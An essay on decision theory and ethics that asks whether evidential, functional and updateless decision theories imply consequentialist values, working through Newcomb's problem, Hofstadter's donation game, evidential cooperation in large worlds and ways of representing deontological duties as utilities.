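# Do acausal decision theories imply consequentialist values?

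## What would it mean for a decision theory to imply values?

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among acts based on what an agent wants and believes. Under all the main rival theories, the agent should pick the act with the highest expected utility. The theories differ on how to work out what would happen if the agent performed each act. Causal decision theorists count only what an act causes, while acausal decision theorists also count what it indicates or settles about events it does not cause, such as the choice a similar person is making in another room.

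Some writers have used acausal decision theory, the subject of what looks like a technical dispute about probability, to argue that people should further the aims of strangers in places that no signal from Earth will ever reach. Such conclusions usually come from an ethical theory. Does a person who accepts an acausal decision theory therefore also accept an ethical outlook, in particular that of the consequentialist, who cares about how the world goes? The answer depends heavily on what "imply" means and on what counts as a consequentialist.

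### Four decision theories

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable it is if the agent performs the act. Decision theories differ over what that "if" means. Someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias and sees heads has evidence that the next toss will land heads too, although the first toss doesn't influence the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses this example to distinguish being a sign of a good outcome from producing one.

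Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts signs. The agent supposes that she performs the act, revises all her beliefs as she would on hearing a piece of news, and asks how good the world then looks. Armendt gives the formula, which is Richard Jeffrey's, as

V(A) = Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | A) · V(A & Cᵢ)

where A is the act, the Cᵢ are its possible consequences, and P(Cᵢ | A) is the probability of Cᵢ conditional on A. Only the agent's evidence stays fixed. If her act correlates with some fact, the probability of that fact moves with the act, even if the fact lies in the past or in another galaxy.

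Causal decision theory (CDT) holds fixed everything that the act does not cause. In David Lewis's version,

U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · U(Kᵢ & A)

where each Kᵢ is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. The probability of Kᵢ carries no condition on A. Choosing one act over another therefore cannot make a welcome hypothesis more likely within the calculation.

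The two formulas give different answers in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

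If the 99% is the chance that the prediction matches the act, whichever act it is, then under EDT taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one. Under CDT, if q is the agent's probability that the million is already there, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the agent takes both.

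Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, holds less fixed than CDT and more than EDT. An agent who follows it thinks of her choice as the output of a mathematical function that her reasoning computes. The predictor computed much the same function when modelling her. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators that both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. The agent asks what would follow if the function had a different output, and lets everything that depends causally or logically on that output vary. The prediction depends on it, so she takes one box.

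When a follower of FDT considers a different choice, she holds fixed whatever is only statistically correlated with it, unlike the usual follower of EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion gives people a love of smoking and also, in 99% of cases, lung cancer. Smoking itself is harmless. The usual follower of EDT refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, though some philosophers have worked out versions of EDT on which she smokes. Followers of CDT and FDT smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed FDT, admit that it has a large gap. An agent needs to know which facts depend logically on which others, and nobody yet knows how to work that out in general.

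Updateless decision theory (UDT) changes a further thing. Its originator, Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, described an agent that chooses the output of its own algorithm without first revising its probabilities in the light of what it has observed. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states a form of the theory in which the agent picks a whole policy f, a mapping from every possible input to an output, so as to maximise

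EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

where E ranges over possible histories of the world and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to history E if it implements f. The agent does this sum before it looks at any input, and afterwards simply does what the best policy prescribes.

The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she pays you $10,000, but only if she predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails. An agent who takes that as settled sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss the policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. It keeps the beliefs it started with and treats its observations as inputs to a policy. This approach is not clearly distinct from FDT, since Yudkowsky and Soares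 say they too prefer a formulation in which agents choose policies.

None of the acausal theories has won general acceptance. Defenders of CDT grant that people who take one box end up richer, but reply that the predictor is paying people to be irrational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) makes this reply about a variant in which both boxes are transparent, and holds that taking both is rational even though most people who do so get $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a causal decision theorist can advise people, before the prediction is made, to become disposed to take one box, while still calling the act itself a mistake. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that Newcomb cases favour CDT, that other cases favour EDT, and that a correct account must differ from both. We can ask what an acausal theory would imply about values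 without taking a side in this dispute.

### The donation game

Newcomb's problem has one chooser and a predictor, but the link to ethics comes from cases with many choosers whose decisions correlate. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described such an experiment, which he had run on friends and colleagues. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) simplifies it as follows.

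Hofstadter sends twenty people the same letter. Each must reply C or D without talking to the others. Sending C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, while sending D adds $5 to the sender's own. The letter says he chose them because they think alike about strange problems like this one. Each player cares only about her own bank balance.

If all twenty send C, each receives 19 × $2 = $38. If all send D, each receives $5. But whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by sending D than by sending C. She gets $43 instead of $38 if the others all send C, and $5 instead of nothing if they all send D. Twenty followers of CDT would therefore all send D. Hofstadter argued that they should send C, because if reasoning leads one of them to C, it will lead all of them there. Each should therefore choose what is best on the assumption that similar reasoners choose alike. He called this superrationality.

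The assumption need not hold exactly. Write p for the probability that another given player sends C if I send C, and r for the probability that she sends C if I send D. By EDT's formula, sending C is worth 19 × $2 × p = $38p to me. Sending D is worth $5 + $38r. So C is the better choice when

38p > 5 + 38r, that is, when p − r > 5/38 ≈ 0.13.

If p is 0.6 and r is 0.4, C is worth $22.80 and D is worth $20.20. If the correlation weakens so that p is 0.55 and r is 0.45, C is worth $20.90 and D is worth $22.10, so the player should defect. The same condition follows from Oesterheld's two-player formula, under which a player should cooperate when the benefit from the other side's cooperation exceeds the player's own gain from defecting divided by p − r.

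The threshold depends on the number of players, n, and equals 5 divided by 2(n − 1). For two players it is 2.5, and since a difference between probabilities can't exceed 1, even perfect copies should send D. For 1,001 players it is 0.0025. In a larger group, a weaker resemblance between players is enough to make C worth sending. The players remain as selfish as they were at the start, and they send C because doing so is evidence that they will get more money themselves.

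Knowledge about the other players can remove the effect. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who predicts the replies almost perfectly and tells a player, as she posts her card, that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so the difference p − r falls towards zero and she does better with D. People on Earth usually have plenty of such outside evidence about one another, so Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few uses among them.

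### Counterparts in a very large universe

Many cosmologists think the universe is much larger than the part we can observe, and perhaps infinite. A universe that large probably contains many civilisations, some with agents who think about choices like the donation game much as some humans do. We can call such an agent a counterpart. Her choice correlates with yours, although neither of you can affect the other. No one can tell you about her, so your own reasoning is among the best evidence you have about hers. The correlation with any single counterpart may be very weak, but there may be a great many of them. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents do not correlate with us at all on this question, that a billion do, and that each of these is one percentage point more likely to cooperate if we do. We should then expect ten million more cooperators if we cooperate than if we do not.

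These numbers are only illustrative, and they rest on an assumption that nobody knows how to check. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, from a group that studies how to reduce suffering, concedes that it is very hard to tell which similarities in reasoning matter. It also notes that if the universe already contains infinite value, no act seems to raise the total. This problem affects any ethical theory that adds up value across the universe.

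Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal to treat this situation as a donation game. In Oesterheld's example, one agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little remains. She can produce one more unit of what she values, or she can foster a happy society with art and science, which produces 100 units of what various distant agents value. Another agent, who lives elsewhere, cares mainly about art and interesting events. Her world is full of both, but also of suffering that she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, the first agent's decision to help other agents' values indicates that the second will do the same, and each ends up with more of what she wants. Oesterheld argues that all cooperators should in effect maximise a single weighted sum of their utility functions, called the compromise utility function.

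Oesterheld called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, while the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of later work calls it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). It differs from acausal trade, in which two parties each simulate the other's decision procedure to establish that cooperation on one side guarantees it on the other. An agent in ECL simulates no one and instead treats her own decision as evidence of how reasoners like her decide.

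In ECL, the reward arrives in places the agent will never see, rather than in a bank account as in the donation game. This difference raises the suspicion that acausal reasoning and consequentialist values go together.

### What makes values consequentialist

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. That is a thesis about morality, so a question about what agents want needs a matching definition for motives. A convenient one is that an agent has consequentialist values to the extent that she cares about how the world goes, as opposed to caring only about her own acts, character or states of mind. A woman who will not lie, even to prevent ten other people from lying, has a non-consequentialist value. If she instead wants as little lying in the world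 as possible, her value is consequentialist, and she may tell one lie to prevent the ten. A concern for rights can also be consequentialist. The encyclopedia describes theories on which an act is right if it minimizes rights violations, and these permit some violations in order to prevent others.

Most people's values are mixed, so "consequentialist" will often describe a part of what someone wants.

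Consequentialist values need not be impartial. Someone who wants nothing except more goats in Texas looks only at consequences, and the encyclopedia accepts the corresponding moral theory, though absurd, as consequentialist on a broad definition. Egoism, the theory that each person should pursue her own good, also counts on that definition. Some philosophers exclude egoism because they reserve the word for theories on which the value of an outcome does not depend on who is assessing it. The description in terms of motives fits some egoists and not others. An egoist who wants to found a dynasty that outlasts him cares about how the world goes. One who wants only pleasant experiences does not, although a moral theory built around his pleasure would still look only at consequences. Impartial values are the special case in which an agent cares about the world and gives no extra weight to herself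 or her group.

Utilitarianism is more specific still. The encyclopedia breaks the classic version, that of Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, into eleven claims. They include the claims that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, that value adds up, that everyone's good counts equally, and that we may aim only at the best outcome. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so an argument that acausal reasoners must care about outcomes would leave nearly all of utilitarianism unsupported.

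Consequentialist values are easy to confuse with choosing by expected utility, because both involve ranking outcomes. But in decision theory an "outcome" can cover anything the agent cares about, including her own conduct. If she dreads having broken a promise, she assigns a low utility to outcomes in which she has broken it. Some philosophers have argued that every plausible moral theory can be recast this way as a form of consequentialism. If they are right, and if recasting a theory is enough to make it consequentialist, then everyone with a utility function has consequentialist values, and it is trivial that acausal decision theories imply them. The question is substantive only if "consequentialist values" is defined so that some agents with utility functions lack them.

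Decision theorists also sometimes use "consequentialism" to mean separability, the rule that a choice depends only on what can still happen. An agent can follow or break that rule whatever her ethical views. In ordinary speech, a consequence is something an act causes, so the good news an act conveys about a distant counterpart is not a consequence. Caring about how the world goes doesn't settle whether one should choose acts for what they cause or for what they are evidence of. For example, two people who would both give their winnings from Newcomb's problem to famine relief can still disagree about whether to take one box or two.

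### Four things "imply" could mean

On the strictest reading, the claim that acausal decision theories imply consequentialist values means that nobody could consistently accept such a theory without having those values. The claim's truth depends only on the theories' formulas and the assumptions behind them, so surveys are irrelevant. For example, a coherent description of an agent who follows EDT but has no consequentialist values would refute the claim for EDT, even if no such agent has ever existed.

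A weaker claim is that acausal reasoning gives an agent reason, by the values she already has, to act as a consequentialist would, or even to become one. These are different results. A merchant who cares nothing for honesty may have good reason to deal honestly, and he may or may not also have reason to become someone who values honesty for its own sake. To test such a claim, one has to specify an agent's starting values and beliefs and work out what the theory recommends. The result can depend on quantities such as p − r in the donation game, so the claim may hold for some agents and fail for others. Observing an agent's behavior will not settle whether her values have changed, since a merchant who values honesty and one who is honest only because it benefits him can behave the same way.

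"Imply" might also mean that anyone can accept an acausal theory, but only agents with certain values have any use for it. Testing this requires asking, for each application, where the benefits of acausal reasoning fall and whether an agent with given values would count them as benefits. Newcomb's problem offers money, which is useful for almost any goal. ECL offers changes in places the agent cannot causally affect, and the Center on Long-Term Risk lists moral concern for such places among the requirements for ECL.

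Finally, the claim may be statistical, meaning that agents who reason acausally hold consequentialist values more often than other agents do. Researchers could test this in humans with a survey that asks the same people about Newcomb's problem and about ethics. Nobody can survey alien species or future AI systems, so the argument about them has to rely on the processes that shape such minds, such as natural selection or training. Entailment would guarantee an association, at least among consistent agents, but an association would be poor evidence of entailment. Both views might be popular in the same philosophy departments for reasons unrelated to logic, or people who already care about distant outcomes might be more likely to study acausal decision theory.

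## Can an agent with any values use an acausal decision theory?

We can refute the claim that acausal decision theories entail consequentialist values by describing one agent who consistently follows such a theory and lacks those values. This should be easy, judging by the formulas. EDT and CDT both multiply probabilities by values, and they differ only in the probabilities. The agent supplies the values, so she might care about the happiness of everyone who will ever live, the number of goats in Texas, or her own record of telling the truth.

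### Sadists who cooperate

Oesterheld defends this independence of values from decision theory because his proposal for cooperation across the universe depends on it. Some moral realists think that moral facts are as real as scientific ones, and that any rational agent who looks into morality will come to accept them. If being rational includes using the right decision theory, then perhaps everyone who uses it ends up with the same values. Distant agents would then have little reason to trade favours, because they would already want the same things.

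He replies that agents can cooperate without having found the correct decision theory, because several rival theories recommend cooperation. He adds that Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik agree that acausal considerations matter but have very different values. This example involves only two people, and it is evidence only against convergence on a single set of values, because two people could disagree about which outcomes are good while both caring mainly about outcomes.

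His main argument is that a decision theory concerns how to achieve goals, whatever they are. He imagines a donation game for twenty sadists who enjoy only torturing others and who reason alike. Instead of dollars, they win hours of torturing a slave. If we keep Hofstadter's numbers, each sadist gets 38 hours when all twenty cooperate and 5 hours when all defect. Sadists who follow EDT cooperate if their choices correlate strongly enough, and they inflict 760 hours of torture in total, while sadists who follow CDT all defect and inflict 100.

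Someone could combine the correct theory of choice with the correct moral view and call the result a decision theory. Oesterheld allows for this. The combined theory would entail good values only because its designer had included them. A sadist would do worse by her own standards if she adopted it, and she could still use the ordinary theory instead.

Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom have defended a similar view, called the orthogonality thesis, that rationality and final goals can vary independently. Oesterheld's version concerns what is possible in principle. He expects values and decision theories to correlate somewhat in practice, but thinks the correlation is very unlikely to be strong enough to undermine his proposal.

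The sadists show that using an acausal theory does not make an agent kind or impartial. They are a less clear counterexample to the claim that acausal theories imply consequentialist values. A sadist who cares only about her own pleasure does not care how the world goes, so she lacks consequentialist values under the definition in terms of motives. But anyone who counts egoism as a form of consequentialism will say that she has consequentialist values and that her ranking of outcomes is horrible.

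### Do acausal theories count more consequences?

Some people have argued on LessWrong, the forum where Wei Dai published updateless decision theory, that acausal theories are more consequentialist than CDT. A consequentialist wants the best outcome, while a deontologist wants to follow the correct rules even when the outcome is worse. In Newcomb's problem, someone who takes one box can expect a million dollars, which we might call an acausal consequence of her choice. Followers of CDT ignore this consequence and keep to a rule that almost always leaves them with $1,000. On this argument, they behave like deontologists, and people who reason acausally are the better consequentialists because they consider more consequences.

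A causal decision theorist would reply that she also chooses by outcomes, since she expects taking both boxes to leave her $1,000 richer than taking one. She disagrees with the acausal decision theorist about which outcome to assign to each act.

Even if she is wrong about that, the argument uses "consequentialist" in two senses, first for how an agent chooses acts given her values and then for the values themselves. The cooperating sadists take account of more consequences than the defecting ones, which makes them better at bringing about torture. An agent can choose by outcomes in the fullest sense and still value only her own pleasure or her own honesty.

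*Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, a 2011 post by the LessWrong user orthonormal, makes a more careful case for combining the two. It uses an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants, and a healthy traveller with matching organs comes in for a check-up. Nobody would suspect the surgeon if the traveller disappeared. According to the post, a surgeon who cares about everyone's welfare would kill him if she followed CDT and were confident of keeping it secret, but not if she followed timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. If that theory favoured the killing, other people could work this out and would avoid any hospital whose doctors used it.

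Orthonormal sums this up, without proof, as an inequality in which your true valuation of all consequences plus a good decision theory is at least as good as any deontology. The valuation and the decision theory are separate terms. The surgeon spares the traveller because she already cares about public health. If she wanted only to save her five patients, she would gain nothing by sparing him.

One commenter on the post imagined a law that lets the police openly kill anyone whose organs could save five people. The law would not make people more afraid of hospitals, but the commenter found it almost as disturbing as the original case. Others replied that it would have other bad effects, since people would avoid genetic tests or damage their own health to make their organs useless. They may be right, but someone who thinks the law wrongs its victims can object to it regardless of these effects.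 That objection comes from a value, such as respect for a right not to be killed, and changing decision theories would not give someone that value.

*Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* (2020) makes a similar proposal from academic philosophy. It keeps the view that consequences determine which acts are right, but adjusts the decision theory used to choose acts to account for the question "What if everybody did that?" As in the surgeon's case, consequentialism is a premise of the proposal.

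### Duties as utilities

A person who cares about her own conduct is a harder test than a sadist, because expected utility requires a ranking of outcomes and a duty not to lie does not seem to be one. If a utility function could not represent such a duty, only people who valued outcomes could use EDT, and the entailment claim would be true.

To "consequentialize" a moral theory is to rewrite it as a ranking of outcomes. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes James Dreier's method, which is to take the features of an act that a theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. A broken promise then counts as a bad consequence, and under an absolute ban on promise-breaking it outweighs all others. The method relies on a broad notion of an outcome, in which an act's outcome is everything that would be the case if the agent performed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's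 *Consequentializing* describes this notion as now standard.

Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking one of his own. If broken promises are simply bad, then one broken promise is better than two, and Abe should break his. Consequentializers who want to avoid this result let the ranking differ from person to person. Abe may rank a world where he breaks his promise below one where Bert and Carl break theirs, perhaps because he has a special responsibility for his own promises. His value is then agent-relative. McNaughton and Rawling (1998) call a reason agent-relative when its ultimate statement must refer to the agent.

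Douglas Portmore, in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), argued that we can rewrite any plausible non-consequentialist theory in this way without changing its verdicts about what is right and wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar rewrites his own deontological theory so that he can apply decision theory to it when the facts are uncertain. He does not claim that the rewritten version explains why acts are wrong. Someone who wants to follow EDT only needs a utility function that ranks her options as her duties do, and it can leave out the reasons for those duties.

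Dreier has also argued that a theory and its rewritten version differ only in notation, which would make the entailment claim trivial. But Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, argued that the distinction between agent-neutral theories, which give everyone the same aims, and agent-centred theories matters more than the distinction between consequentialist theories and the rest. We can then ask the nontrivial question of whether an acausal theory entails agent-neutral aims.

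Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, rejects the claim about notation because moral theories also explain why acts are right or wrong. Two people may agree that an act is right, one because it maximises the good and the other because it respects people as ends in themselves. If Schroeder is correct, a woman who refuses to lie because she respects her listener does not acquire a new motive when a theorist represents her refusal with a number.

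Brown thinks that the technique has limits, and he defines consequentialism exactly enough to prove it. In his model, a moral theory takes an agent and a set of possible worlds that she could bring about, and returns the worlds that she may choose. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that the permitted worlds are always those at the top. Brown proves that a theory passes this test if and only if it meets three conditions:

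- Any two agents who face the same set of worlds may choose the same ones.
- In every situation, the agent may choose at least one world.
- If a theory permits x and forbids y in one situation, it never permits y in a situation where x is also available.

A rule against violating rights fails the first condition. Under it, I ought to prefer a world in which only you violate a right to one in which only I do, and you ought to have the opposite preference. Absolute prohibitions fail the second condition if they can conflict, because an agent may then have no permitted option.

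In Brown's example of a theory that fails the third condition, an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the highest total well-being available. When the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the cutoff is 96, so the theory permits the option worth 100 and forbids the one worth 80. If we replace the option worth 120 with one worth 60, the cutoff falls to 80 and the theory permits both.

The first of these limits, that everyone must share a single ranking, does not matter here, because someone who maximises expected utility needs only a ranking of her own. Brown requires a shared ranking because he takes consequentialism to be the view that we all ought to maximise one thing, the good. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* also disputes this limit, arguing that even agent-neutral consequentialists can accept agent-centred rules if they assess states of affairs from a first-person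 perspective.

The other two limits do restrict which values a utility function can express. Among finitely many options, at least one always has the highest expected utility, so the agent cannot treat them all as forbidden. And no fixed utilities can place 100 above 80 in the first of Brown's situations and equal to 80 in the second. Describing outcomes more finely could avoid this, by counting "80 when 120 was available" and "80 when 100 was the most available" as different outcomes. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* goes further than Brown by arguing that even Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics resist the technique.

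But these restrictions come from maximising expected utility, which CDT also does. If a duty does not fit into EDT's formula, it does not fit into CDT's either. People who hold such duties may have a reason to distrust decision theory as a whole, but no special reason to distrust its acausal versions.

### One lie to prevent five

Suppose that N agents, you and your counterparts, face the same choice in regions that cannot affect one another, and that you will certainly all make the same choice. Each of you can tell one lie to prevent five other people nearby from telling one lie each. If you lie, there will be N lies in total, and if you refuse, there will be 5N.

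An agent who wants as few lies as possible overall should lie. This does not depend on perfect correlation. Let p be the probability that a given counterpart lies if you lie, and r the probability that she lies if you refuse. A counterpart who lies accounts for one lie and a counterpart who refuses accounts for five, so the expected totals are

if you lie: 1 + (N − 1)(5 − 4p)

if you refuse: 5 + (N − 1)(5 − 4r)

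Under EDT, lying therefore reduces the expected number of lies by 4 + 4(N − 1)(p − r). A follower of CDT holds the counterparts' choices fixed, so she expects a reduction of only 4. Both agents lie, but the follower of EDT expects a larger reduction, which is 44 if N is 1,001 and p − r is 0.01.

We can represent an agent whose only aim is not to lie by giving her a utility of −1 if she lies and 0 if she does not. Her utility function does not include her counterparts' lies or the lies she could prevent. Under both EDT and CDT, lying has an expected utility of −1 and refusing has 0, so she refuses however large N is.

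She would have done the same under CDT, but the two theories can lead her to different choices in a version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose her employer is going to make her tell eleven lies, and she wants to tell as few as she can. A transparent box contains a letter that excuses her from one of them. An opaque box contains a letter that excuses her from the other ten if a predictor foresaw that she would take only that box, and otherwise it is empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, then under EDT she expects to avoid 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lies by taking only the opaque box and 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.1 by taking both, so she takes only the opaque box, whereas under CDT she would take both.

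This agent follows EDT, acts differently from a follower of CDT, and cares only about her own conduct. She has no consequentialist values, so EDT does not imply them. FDT does not imply them either. If she followed FDT, she would take one box because the prediction depends on her decision procedure. UDT needs separate treatment, because an updateless agent assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, and it is not obvious what "I" refers to in such a history.

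Her aim is still weaker than the duty many deontologists have in mind. They think it can be wrong to lie now even to prevent several later lies of one's own. We can represent this duty too, by giving the agent the aim "that I do not lie now", which refers to the present moment.

### Rules that remove options

Absolute duties are harder to represent, because no finite utility is low enough. Schroeder describes the usual solution, in which each agent with an absolute duty not to lie assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. But if every option carries some small chance that she will eventually lie, every option has an expected utility of minus infinity, and she has no way to choose between them.

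Dreier's recipe avoids this by giving the duty strict priority. The agent compares her options first by how likely she is to lie and uses everything else only to break ties, so even the slightest difference in that probability decides her choice. With EDT this can have strange results. Suppose that a single gene causes both a love of poker and a tendency to lie, and that playing poker does not itself cause anyone to lie. If an agent doesn't know whether she has the gene, playing is evidence that she will lie in future. By the usual calculation under EDT she must give up poker, however much she enjoys it, while under CDT she may play. An agent can consistently combine EDT with this strict priority, but few deontologists would want to.

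Robert Nozick introduced side constraints in contrast to a "utilitarianism of rights", on which we should minimise the total number of violations. An agent with a side constraint instead deletes every option that breaks the rule, then picks the remaining option with the highest expected utility. She doesn't need to give lying a utility at all. In the case of the five lies, refusing is the only option left, so she doesn't need a decision theory to choose. In most situations she will have several honest options, and she can rank those by EDT, CDT or FDT. A player in the donation game who never lies can still send C because of what it indicates about the other players. Under UDT the options are policies, so she deletes every policy that would have her lie in response to any input.

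She will sometimes lose out because of this. If a predictor rewards people who are willing to lie, she won't get the reward, just as she wouldn't get an ordinary bribe to lie.

Uncertainty is a bigger problem. Someone who refuses to kill must decide whether she may drive to work, given a tiny chance that she will run somebody over. If she rules out every option with any chance of killing, she may have none left, and if she allows risks below some threshold, she has to say where it lies and why. Lazar turned to consequentializing to handle this kind of uncertainty. Deontologists face the problem under every decision theory, including CDT.

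### Harm that an act only indicates

Acausal reasoning adds one puzzle for people who believe in rules against doing harm. Suppose you and a counterpart each have a button that delivers bread to a neighbour, but hers also kills a bystander, and she knows this. The two of you reason so similarly that if you press your button, she has probably pressed hers. The puzzle is whether you would break a rule against killing by pressing yours.

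You would not on the ordinary understanding of such rules, because you cause nobody's death. Oesterheld observes that deontological duties usually concern the more immediate consequences of our actions. His example is a case where you can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing a fat man off a bridge. Most deontologists think that killing him would violate your duties more than letting the five die would. Yet you could have saved the five, whereas nothing you do will have any effect on your counterpart's victim. If people avoid killing because they are specially responsible for their own acts, that also suggests a narrow rule, since your counterpart is somebody else.

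The narrow reading is harder to defend under FDT, because a close enough counterpart computes the same function as the agent. If the two are exact copies, the agent might regard both presses as hers, and the rule "that I do not kill" would then cover both. Defining an outcome broadly, as everything that would be the case if she pressed the button, does not help her decide, because CDT, EDT and FDT disagree about what that includes.

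In the lying example, a broader rule would only strengthen the case for refusing. If you count the lies told by everyone who decides as you do, lying means N lies and refusing means none. In other cases, the rule would be extremely demanding. If each of the billion correlated agents in Oesterheld's illustration had a deadly button, your delivering bread would indicate ten million additional killings. A person who regarded those killings as her own could hardly do anything, because the corresponding act would probably be lethal in some other agents' situations.

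A follower of EDT can consistently keep to the narrow rule. Her utilities attach to propositions, and "I have caused a death" is a proposition, so she can assign it a utility. She can use causation to define what she must not do, and use evidence to choose among the remaining acts. She may also count the distant deaths as bad news and weigh them against the bread, without regarding herself as the killer. Oesterheld suspects that most defenders of rule-based ethics would see some appeal in reducing torture in distant places, even indirectly.

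## Who has a reason to care about what distant counterparts do?

A woman whose only aim is not to lie herself can follow EDT, and doing so benefits her when a predictor may have put something she wants in an opaque box. But she gains nothing from evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). If she helps other people's values, she may take this as evidence that a great many distant agents are helping hers. Those agents cannot reach her, so they cannot help her avoid lying, and she doesn't care how much people lie where those agents live.

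Her case refutes the claim that acausal theories entail consequentialist values. Anyone can accept an acausal theory, but her case leaves open the possibility that only agents with certain values have a use for ECL, since its benefits to participants are changes to places they will never see.

### Five conditions for taking part

Oesterheld lists five conditions that a participant must meet for ECL to benefit her:

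1. She cares, at least to some extent, about states of the world and not only about her own acts or states of mind.
2. Her concern covers places where other cooperators may live.
3. Other cooperators can work out what she values in enough detail to act on it.
4. Some of them have the power to further those values.
5. If everyone cooperates, everyone does better by her own values than if nobody had cooperated.

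An egoist who wants only pleasant experiences does not care about states of the world in the required sense. Other agents do, but only about states close to home. Someone who wants only more goats in Texas, for example, cares about an outcome that no counterpart in another galaxy can bring about. Oesterheld presumes that some agents care almost exclusively about their own part of the universe, either out of egoism or because the rest seems too absurd to take seriously. Humans appear to fall in between. As he notes, most people in rich countries would save a drowning child in a nearby pond, but they give fairly little to charity and usually prefer local causes, even though the money would do more good in poorer countries.

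Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* sets a stricter condition. It calls an agent's values universe-wide if a large enough impact beyond the reach of light from here would outweigh her other considerations when she compares her options. A man who would pay one dollar, but never more, to spare any number of distant creatures from suffering cares about distant places to some extent, as Oesterheld requires. But his values are not universe-wide in Finnveden's sense, and ECL will never influence him by more than a dollar's worth.

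It is hard to know what distant strangers value because nobody can ask them. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, and that an agent who shared nearly all of them but lacked our dislike of boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. If other species' values are equally fragile, a cooperator who gets one detail wrong may produce something that nobody wants. Oesterheld thinks the danger is smaller. He argues that a world of repetitive happiness would still be much better than a world full of suffering, though he admits that his own values, which prioritize preventing suffering, may be influencing his judgment. A cooperator also doesn't have to serve any particular species. Someone who slightly misses one species' values will serve another's if the values that exist in the universe lie close together, but may serve no one's if they form small, isolated clusters.

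This condition makes ECL worth more to some consequentialists than to others. Finnveden describes a view on which a good future requires getting many complex and specifically human things right, whereas suffering is enough to make a future bad. On that view, many more aliens may share a person's aversion to suffering than share her idea of paradise, so she can expect more help with preventing suffering than with creating that paradise.

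Some values are easy to know but impossible for us to serve. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, a civilisation with art, science, humour and advanced research on decision theory, whose members think about problems like Newcomb's much more readily than humans do. They live in a part of the multiverse with slightly different laws of physics, and their bodies could not exist here. They care only about things that involve Namuhs, and simulated Namuhs do not count. Humans can do nothing for them, so it makes no difference to us which decision theory they use. If they cared instead about every creature that has language or is conscious, humans would qualify and the Namuhs could benefit from what happens on Earth.

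Agents who have universe-wide values and use an acausal theory have no reason to cooperate if compromise gains them nothing, even when every other condition holds. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a queen who wants only paperclips rules one universe, and a king who wants only staples rules another. Each has 100 tons of steel and knows that the other uses the same decision algorithm. If their choices match exactly and the queen turns 10 tons into staples, she can infer that the king is turning 10 tons into paperclips. She expects 90 tons of paperclips in her own universe and 10 tons in his, the same total as without cooperation. If each monarch becomes more efficient at making a product the more of it they make, splitting their steel leaves both worse off. Oesterheld thinks such cases are rare, because most resources suit one goal better than another, and many goals, such as happiness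 and virtue, are compatible.

For ECL to change what an agent does, her choice must also correlate with the choices of agents who want something different, since those who share her values are already furthering them. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) thinks it plausible that agents correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't, and so he doubts that ECL should guide humans or early AI systems. Finnveden is less pessimistic. He points out that the argument for ECL is much the same whatever one's values are, so a person's response to it should be some evidence of how people with other values respond. But he grants that the agents most like her may also be the ones who share her values. He guesses that his own choices are at least 10% as much evidence about agents with different values as about agents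 with his own, though it is hard to see how anyone could check this.

### Rule-followers who want others to keep the rules

If ECL participants must be consequentialists, there may be few of them. Oesterheld cites a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers described their views as consequentialist.

He replies that most people's values are mixed. He doubts that many consequentialists could bring themselves to commit murder or torture, even if they were confident that it would have the best results. People who believe in rules often defend them by pointing to their effects, for example by saying that a society with a rule against theft is better than one without. John Rawls, who was not a consequentialist, wrote that a moral doctrine that ignored consequences altogether would be irrational.

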